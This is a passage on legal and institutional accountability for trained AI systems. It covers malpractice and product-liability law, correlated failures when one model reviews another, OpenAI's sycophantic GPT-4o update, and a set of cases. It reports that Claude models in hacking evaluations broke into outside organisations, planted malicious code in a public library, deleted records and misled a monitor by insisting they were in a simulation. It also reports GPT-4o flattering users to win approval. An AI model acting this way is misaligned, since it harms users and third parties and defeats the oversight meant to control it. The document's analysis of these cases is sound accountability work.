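The law professor Bryan Choi thinks this is the wrong reason. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), he argues that the malpractice standard suits work that society depends on, where mistakes can do severe harm and experts cannot agree on one correct method. Some patients die and some programs fail even when the doctor or programmer is competent, so a court that applied its own idea of reasonable care might punish bad luck. The malpractice standard instead sets a minimum of competence and tolerates a range of methods above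 it. It also protects defendants, since a developer who followed a respectable practice could escape liability even if a better one existed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried about this protection when they considered leaving engineers to define reasonable care for AI.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi reaches a different conclusion about trained systems and favours strict liability at first. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts agree and the malpractice standard where they do not. Choi argues that society did not yet depend on AI as it did on ordinary software, so there was less reason to shield its developers. Deep-learning methods were also more uniform than conventional programming, which might let experts agree on basic standards. The argument for starting with strict liability gets weaker as hospitals, banks and software companies come to rely on AI. The research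 on emergent misalignment suggests that experts will agree sooner on some questions, such as how to keep test data separate, than on others, such as how far the effects of narrow training will spread.

Most victims would sue the company in any case, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work and has more money than the employees do.

### Lawyers and doctors who rely on a model

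Licensed professionals who use a trained system remain personally answerable for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires lawyers to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports their arguments, and it makes no exception for machine-drafted text. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lawyers' worst offence was continuing to vouch for the cases after the judge had questioned whether they existed. In *United States v. Cohen*, where bad faith was not established, the court imposed no sanctions.

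For the most part, lawyers can no longer excuse themselves by saying they did not know ChatGPT could invent cases. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients. Restrepo and colleagues describe a senior lawyer in Massachusetts who tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations, although the professional rules make senior lawyers responsible for supervising such work. They also argue, from a much simplified model of how a language model works, that fabrication is a predictable result of the technology. The legal conclusion doesn't depend on that theory, since anyone who has read about *Mata* can foresee the problem.

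For doctors, much depends on whether the model recommends standard care, meaning what competent doctors normally do for such a patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the combinations in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Four of them end in injury:

| Model recommends | Was the advice right? | Doctor | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes |
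| Standard care | No | Follows it | No |
| Something else | Yes | Rejects it | No |
| Something else | No | Follows it | Yes |

In all four cases, the doctor is liable only for departing from standard care, whatever the model advised. This gives doctors a reason to use a model mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, even where its unusual advice is better. The pattern could change if using a particular model became standard care.

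These rules work tolerably well because professionals can check the model's output against another source. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and a doctor can compare a recommendation with clinical guidelines. An engineer who approves a pedestrian detector has no reference that lists the right score for every scene. The nearest equivalent of "reasonable inquiry" is good testing, which an engineer rarely controls alone.

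### Approving code that a model wrote

Engineers now also approve ordinary code drafted by a trained system. An investigator can read this code and find the faulty line, but the engineer named in the file's history may never have worked out what that line does. Under the 1999 code of ethics, that engineer still needs a well-founded belief that the software is safe.

A common answer is to have another model review the code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this may add less protection than it appears to. Let b be the probability that the first model writes a flaw in a given task, and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the share in which a flaw gets through is:

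average of (b × t) = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if both models tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that 10% of tasks are hard, and that b and t are both 0.55 on those and 0.05 on the rest. Each then averages 0.1, and a manager who assumed independence would expect 100 flaws to go undetected in 10,000 tasks. The correct expected number is 325, because 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325.

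Human teams have the same problem, since some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data make it worse, because one model tends to accept the patterns that another tends to write. Buying the reviewing model from a different company may not help much if both companies trained on the same public code. Measurements of pairs of models support this, but nobody has measured it across models that write, defend and attack the same software.

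A human reviewer can also lose some independence by reading the model's verdict before the code and absorbing some of its mistakes. Conventional analysis tools, mathematical proofs and sufficiently different models can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem would leave people three jobs: deciding what the software ought to do, answering for it, and being able to stop it. An engineer who signs off hundreds of generated changes a day may be answering for the software without doing the other two.

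### Who decides inside a company

Four decisions matter most for a trained system: what objective to set, which data to use, whether the test results are good enough, and whether to release. In a large company, different people make these decisions. An engineer may know that the data includes little night footage, while the manager who approves the release sees only an average score.

Banks faced a version of this problem before chatbots existed, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much a portfolio might lose. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which divided the work of managing such models among three roles.

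| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The part of the bank that uses the model | How well it performs and whether people use it properly |
| Validator | Staff with no stake in its approval | Whether its design is sound and its predictions match what happens |
| Auditor | Internal audit | Whether the owner and the validator did their jobs |

The board and senior managers were responsible for the whole arrangement. A bank that bought a model from another company still had to validate it, so it could not simply blame the seller.

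The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the competence to find a model's weaknesses, the incentive to look for them, and the influence to get changes made. JPMorgan Chase showed in 2012 what happens when reviewers have too little influence. Its investment office adopted a new model that cut its estimate of possible daily losses by about half. One of the model's spreadsheets mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The office went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's own report in 2013 found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the investment office and overlooked the model's flaws.

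ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, applies a similar approach to AI in any industry. To be certified, a company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, give staff a way to report concerns, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard covers how the company is run and sets no minimum performance for any model. A certificate can therefore show that somebody was responsible for accepting a detector's miss rate, but not that the rate was acceptable.

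### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows a company making these decisions. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, though nobody had written an instruction for it to be. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

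OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose training scores each answer as (1 − k)Q + kU, where Q measures quality, U is the chance of a thumbs-up, and k is the weight on users' approval. Someone asks about a poor business plan.

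| Answer | Q | U | Score if k = 0.2 | Score if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once k exceeds one third, training favours the flattering answer. Someone who raised k from 0.2 to 0.4 might have wanted only to make the model more helpful, but they would still have made the decision that caused it to flatter.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. The company launched the model on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later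 called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it. In SR 11-7's terms, the testers had the competence to challenge the release but not enough influence to stop it.

OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the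 metrics were good.

OpenAI could identify the reward, the missing test and the launch decision within about a week, without explaining what any parameter did. Its public account uses "we" throughout and does not name the people who made each choice. That is reasonable, because naming a junior engineer publicly could easily create another moral crumple zone. Inside the company, though, somebody needs to know who had the authority to reject those choices.

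### Published statements of intended behaviour

OpenAI could call the flattery a failure partly because it had already written down how its models should behave. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a comparable document that it calls a constitution.

These documents are closer to a statement of requirements than to code. A developer can use them to write training examples and grade answers, but cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters. They help with accountability because they record what the company intended before anything goes wrong. Without that record, a company whose chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision could say that it had been aiming for warmth.

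Specifications help to locate the fault. If a model departs from its specification, the problem lies in the training, the tests or the decision to release. If the model follows the specification and someone is hurt, the people who wrote or approved the specification have to explain themselves. Uber's system in Tempe had the second kind of fault, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings.

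How firmly a company can be held to such a document depends on its wording. US consumer law prohibits misleading claims about a product, and a flat statement that a model never does something could count as one. A statement that the company aims for a certain behaviour promises much less. It may still be useful to a court, because a company that has warned against sycophancy in writing can hardly claim later that it never thought of it. This gives companies an incentive to write less down. OpenAI's remedy, however, was to promise better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. A published specification with a published test result is much harder to explain away than either alone.

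### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company later found a fourth incident. In all four, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet.

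| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public library of Python code, then used credentials leaked from a computer that installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped after recognising that a target was real |
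| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company took this largely at face value. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and identified two failures. The misconfiguration was the immediate cause, without which the incidents would not have happened. The second failure was the models' conduct, which the company called misaligned because the models explained away evidence that the internet was real and pursued the task recklessly.

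To judge the models' conduct, Anthropic mainly read their actions and written reasoning. It also reran the tests from chosen points with altered evidence. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but was much less likely to continue if researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain those actions.

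The assessment that calls the conduct misaligned also traces part of it to Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first version included a few exercises meant to teach the model its limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version and added a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

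Anthropic now says removing the exercises was probably a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through development and trained it further with more of these exercises. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, and the released model about 4.1. The experiment used a broader set of exercises than the company had at the time, so it does not show how much keeping the original ones would have helped. Anthropic also says it found no single root cause.

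The decision resembles OpenAI's a year earlier. In both cases people preferred the more pleasant model, and the warning signs were too weak to settle the matter. Anthropic's staff have a better excuse than OpenAI's, since they had tested for misalignment and found only a small difference. They have less excuse for the test environment. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, which is normal in such tests, but the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. A model without those safeguards needs a more reliable barrier around it, and somebody should have checked that the barrier existed before the tests began.

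The assessment also shows how hard it is for a company to investigate itself. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some with internet access. It found them while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then scanned about 481 million. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and to employees for an independent investigation.

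### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour matters only if the company is willing to keep it, and outsiders have trouble checking whether it does. When a developer writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results, nobody else can tell how close a released model came to failing.

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that outsiders who test only the finished model test too late. Its example was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and has an interest in getting such work, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

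Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of six researchers from METR now had access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' design, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

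METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published in November, shows the effect of such removals. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement much as they previously relied on Anthropic's, which is an improvement only in that METR does not sell the model.

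OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower assignments.

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
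| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Examining models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work.

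Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This affects what Apollo can report about who decided what, because documents often record that a model passed a test, while only the people involved remember that a colleague had doubts, as some of OpenAI's testers did in April 2025. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to discuss the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

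Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but bank examiners represent an authority that can demand records and order changes, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish what it finds.

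## When is a trained system a defective product in US law?

Outside assessors see a company's records only if the company agrees, but a court can order the company to hand them over, usually after someone has been hurt and has sued. In the United States, an injured person can sue a product's maker under product liability law, which judges developed in cases about cars, tools and bottled drinks. Each state has its own version, and Congress has not passed a general statute, although two senators have proposed one for AI, the AI LEAD Act. The plaintiff must normally prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

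### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The examples here involve a car with a trained pedestrian detector.

| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One unit departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One car leaves the factory with its camera pointing too low |
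| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Every car misses people in dark coats, and more night footage would have helped |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The manual does not mention that the detector works poorly after dark |

A manufacturing defect is usually the easiest kind to prove. Someone whose bottle of cola explodes does not need to show that the bottler was careless or suggest a better bottle, because the other bottles show what the maker intended. A design defect requires a judgement about the whole product line, for which courts use two tests.

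Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most drivers would expect automatic braking to work for a person standing in full daylight, but their expectations at dusk are less clear. Consumers may have no expectation about how a chatbot will respond after three months of daily conversation. The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The result usually depends on whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost.

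In many states the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs can instead win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets juries apply that test only if people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. In other California cases, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This rule helps people injured by a trained system, since the developer holds the training data and the test results.

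### Is an unwanted answer a flaw in manufacturing or in design?

Every copy of a released model has the same parameters. If a pedestrian detector gives an image a score of 0.31 in one car, it will give that image the same score in every other car. Courts normally treat a fault that all units share as a design defect, which suggests that learned behaviour is part of the design even though nobody wrote it.

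The opposing argument is that a trained system has a manufacturing defect when it departs from what its maker intended. OpenAI's published Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but in April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. If the Model Spec counts as the intended design, that version departed from it, and plaintiffs would only need to compare the model's replies with the document to show the defect. The company could not defend itself by saying that it had trained the model carefully or that nobody knew a better method.

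It makes more sense to treat a developer's published specification for a chatbot as evidence of what the company led consumers to expect than to treat every departure from it as a manufacturing defect. The manufacturing-defect argument has some merit, because the developer writes down what it wants and then has to find out how the trained model behaves. But the specification only states aims, and nobody can check a model's parameters against it the way an inspector can measure a chair leg against a drawing. Every model also falls short of such aims some of the time, so if each lapse were a manufacturing defect, the developer would be strictly liable for nearly everything its model got wrong. Developers would also have even more reason not to publish a specification.

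Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so a harmful reply may turn up only once in 10,000 attempts. This randomness does little to support the manufacturing argument, because the copy of the model that gave the harmful reply is identical to all the copies that did not, and the developer released every copy with the same odds of giving it. A bad bottle in a batch, by contrast, is physically different from the others.

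Some faults in AI products do resemble a defect in a single bottle. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that errors on some of its servers had made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The fault lay in those servers, not in what the model had learned. If such an error injured someone, a court could sensibly call it a manufacturing defect. A court could also apply that label to a car whose copy of the detector is corrupted during an update.

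A product that keeps learning after sale is harder to classify because each unit eventually has its own parameters. The lift in Matthias's example, which stranded an executive on the 34th floor, might have behaved differently from every other lift its maker had sold. But it had learned as its maker intended, and the fault lay in the learning method and objective that all the lifts shared, so this too looks more like a design defect.

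### What counts as an alternative design for a model?

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis, because no specific piece of programming produces a given output. Since a plaintiff therefore cannot propose a better line of code, she can instead propose a better decision that the people who built and released the model could have made.

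| Alternative | In a pedestrian detector | In a chatbot | What the maker may reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other data | More footage of people at dusk | Fewer stories that romanticise self-harm | Retraining can create new faults |
| Another objective | A heavier penalty for missing a pedestrian | Less weight on users' approval | The car brakes needlessly, or the answers become less helpful |
| Added safeguards | A camera that checks whether the driver is watching | Age checks, and a pause when a user seems to be in danger | People evade them, and they cause false alarms |
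| Narrower release | Use only in daylight | Adults only | Many people lose a useful product |

A plaintiff does not have to explain why the alternative design works. Drug companies can show in a trial that a medicine reduces heart attacks before anyone fully understands how. Similarly, an expert can run two versions of a model on the same questions and count the harmful answers each one gives.

The cost of building the second version is a more serious obstacle. An expert can add a filter to an existing model fairly cheaply, but retraining a large model on other data can cost many millions of dollars. The expert would also have to test the retrained model on unrelated subjects because of the risk of emergent misalignment. So plaintiffs have good reason to look for versions that the developer has already trained. OpenAI had an earlier, less flattering version of GPT-4o to go back to, and Anthropic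 had two versions of Mythos 5 to choose from. The developer's internal tests of a rejected version could be the most useful documents in a case.

The timing of the alternative design also matters. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because that would discourage repairs. Plaintiffs may use it to show that the repair was feasible if the maker denies this. If the alternative is an older version of the model, it existed before the company released the new one, so the company could not dismiss it as hindsight.

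### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

Suppose 2,000 of every million chatbot conversations involve people at risk of harming themselves. The developer released version A, and the plaintiff's expert proposes version B, which uses the same model with a stricter filter.

| Per million conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to people at risk | 60 (3% of 2,000) | 10 (0.5%) |
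| Other people's requests wrongly refused | 4,990 (0.5% of 998,000) | 14,970 (1.5%) |

Both rows are necessary. If designs were compared only on harm, the best one would be a chatbot that refused every request, because it would give no harmful replies.

Version B prevents 50 harmful replies but adds 9,980 refusals, or about 200 for each harmful reply prevented. Suppose also that one harmful reply in 100 leads to a serious injury, which a jury values at $5 million. The expected cost of a harmful reply is then $50,000, and version B is the better design if a wrong refusal costs less than $250 on average. Most refusals probably cost far less, because the user rephrases the question or looks elsewhere. But a refusal could cost more when a nurse urgently needs to know whether a dose is dangerous.

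Version C might apply the strict filter only to children's accounts and to conversations that show signs of distress. If it gave 15 harmful replies and 5,500 wrong refusals, it would prevent 45 harmful replies and add 510 wrong refusals, or about 11 for each harmful reply prevented. Moving from C to B would prevent only five more harmful replies and add almost 1,900 wrong refusals for each. A developer that persuaded the jury to reject version B could still lose if the plaintiff had proposed version C.

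These figures depend on agreement about what to count. In practice, each side would choose its own test conversations, and graders would disagree about which replies were harmful. A jury would also have to decide how to weigh the slight irritation that refusals cause millions of people against injuries that devastate a few.

### Is software a product at all?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and for decades courts mostly treated software as a service or as information. The contract customers had accepted usually governed their complaints about it. Berbari and Laws, in *From Code to Courtroom*, trace this to a body of law that concerned physical goods. The 1998 *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but allows other things to count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Tennessee and Ohio limit their product liability statutes to tangible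 items.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as "a software-based service", which is reasonable because the model runs on the company's computers, the company can change it overnight, and users never receive a copy. But millions of people get the same mass-produced system on terms they cannot negotiate, which is much closer to buying a car than to consulting a lawyer. The question of whether a system is a product or a service does not arise for a detector installed in a car, since the car is certainly a product.

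Several courts now ask whether the feature that allegedly caused the harm is a product, rather than whether the whole app is. In 2023 a federal court in California did this for social media, separately examining age checks, screen-time limits, obstacles to deleting an account and the design of algorithms. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a federal court in Kansas considered a ride-hailing app that had allegedly approved a driver whose photograph did not match his licence. The driver and an accomplice then sexually assaulted a passenger. The court let her product liability claim proceed because it concerned the app's systems for verifying drivers. Software that matches faces is normally a trained system, so this pleading-stage ruling comes closer than most to treating a learned error as a product defect.

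If a court decides that software is a service, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence but has to prove carelessness. In October 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products under product liability law but allowed negligence claims against their owners to continue, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*.

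### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, and had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

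The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). Its order therefore does not establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

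The judge treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She classed four complaints as being about design: the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. She classed sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content.

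The distinction between design and content works well for features that programmers can add without changing the model, such as an age check or a reporting button, but poorly for anything the model has learned to say. According to the complaint, characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. A language model produces such words with the same parameters that produce the rest of its conversation. If these mannerisms count as design because the company chose to offer humanlike characters, then the way a character talks about death is also design.

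#### Google as a supplier

Google did not sell the app. Garcia alleged that the founders began building the app's underlying model while working at Google, and that Google later contributed technology and supplied the specialised computing the app depended on. She also alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety policies when it refused to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot the founders had built.

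Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the final product and the integration made that product defective. The judge found the allegations sufficient, though she noted that it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer that helps a customer build a model into an app takes on more legal risk than one that publishes its research. Either could still be sued over a component that was itself defective.

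The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The law professor Eric Goldman criticises this part of the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, noting that the court relied on concerns Google's employees had raised by 2021 and could not consider evidence of what Google then did about them. Every ruling at this stage has that limit, which is a good reason not to treat this one as a finding about what Google knew.

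#### The speech defence

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, because a chatbot's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. The judge accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model counted as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets AI decide which posts are hateful.

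FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defence does deserve a fuller answer. People use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and a developer that had to pay whenever an idea harmed someone might stop its chatbot from discussing those subjects. Courts have protected books, films and games from similar claims for that reason.

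Learned behaviour weakens one version of the speech defence. A company that says nobody there chose the chatbot's words can hardly also claim that those words express its own message. The argument from users' rights avoids this contradiction because it depends on what people want to read, not on who wrote it.

In July 2025 the judge declined to let the defendants appeal on the question immediately. Character.AI then settled without a trial (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no higher court will use the case to decide whether a chatbot is a product or its output is speech.

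### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and testified that she had become addicted. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, automatic playback and notifications. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial*). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

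The jury's verdict concerned the platforms' design, but it rested on negligence and failure to warn rather than a strict-liability design defect, because the California court had already ruled that the platforms were not products. The difference between negligence and strict liability may matter little in practice in a case like this one, where the jury decided that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous for children.

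The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. After the trial, the companies argued that it protected them in this case. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected that argument on 9 June, ruling that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that YouTube's features would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction" whatever the content.

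Kuhl's reasoning fits trained systems quite well, because a developer chooses what a system should maximise, though not each result. But design and content are hard to separate completely, because an endless feed would not keep a child awake if the child did not want to watch the videos. The companies say the claim is an attempt to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment, and Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that they had appealed.

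Meta and YouTube also disputed the cause of K.G.M.'s problems. Meta pointed to her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. She only had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and 10 of the 12 jurors consistently sided with her. The $6 million is a tiny sum for these companies, but this was a test case for thousands of similar pending lawsuits.

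### The Tesla verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a rare case in which a jury found the maker of a product containing a trained system liable. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

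McGee had misused the system in several ways. Tesla's instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot on such a road, and he had pressed the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design defects that the judge nevertheless allowed a jury to consider before the trial:

- Drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads that it could not handle.
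- Autopilot did too little to make sure that they were watching the road. If a driver ignored its warnings, it switched itself off, but the driver could turn it on again by putting the car in park and then back in drive.

McGee had triggered this lockout 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but the judge left the question to the jury. The alternative designs were therefore to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and to strengthen the lockout. A programmer could write both as rules. The plaintiffs did not need to explain why Autopilot's trained vision system had failed to stop the car.

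In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It had to pay that share of the compensation, plus punitive damages.

| Damages against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The total compensation was about $129 million, so McGee's share of the fault reduced the amount Tesla owed by roughly $86 million. Misuse was therefore a partial defence, though it had been a complete one in an earlier Autopilot trial, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The outcomes may have differed partly because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not misused anything. The jury in Miami could also consider how Tesla had advertised Autopilot, which matters because misuse is easier to foresee when the maker has encouraged it. In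 a 2016 promotional video, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). It asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that it should not pay for what a distracted driver did and that the punitive damages broke Florida law. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports these arguments and breaks down the damages. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

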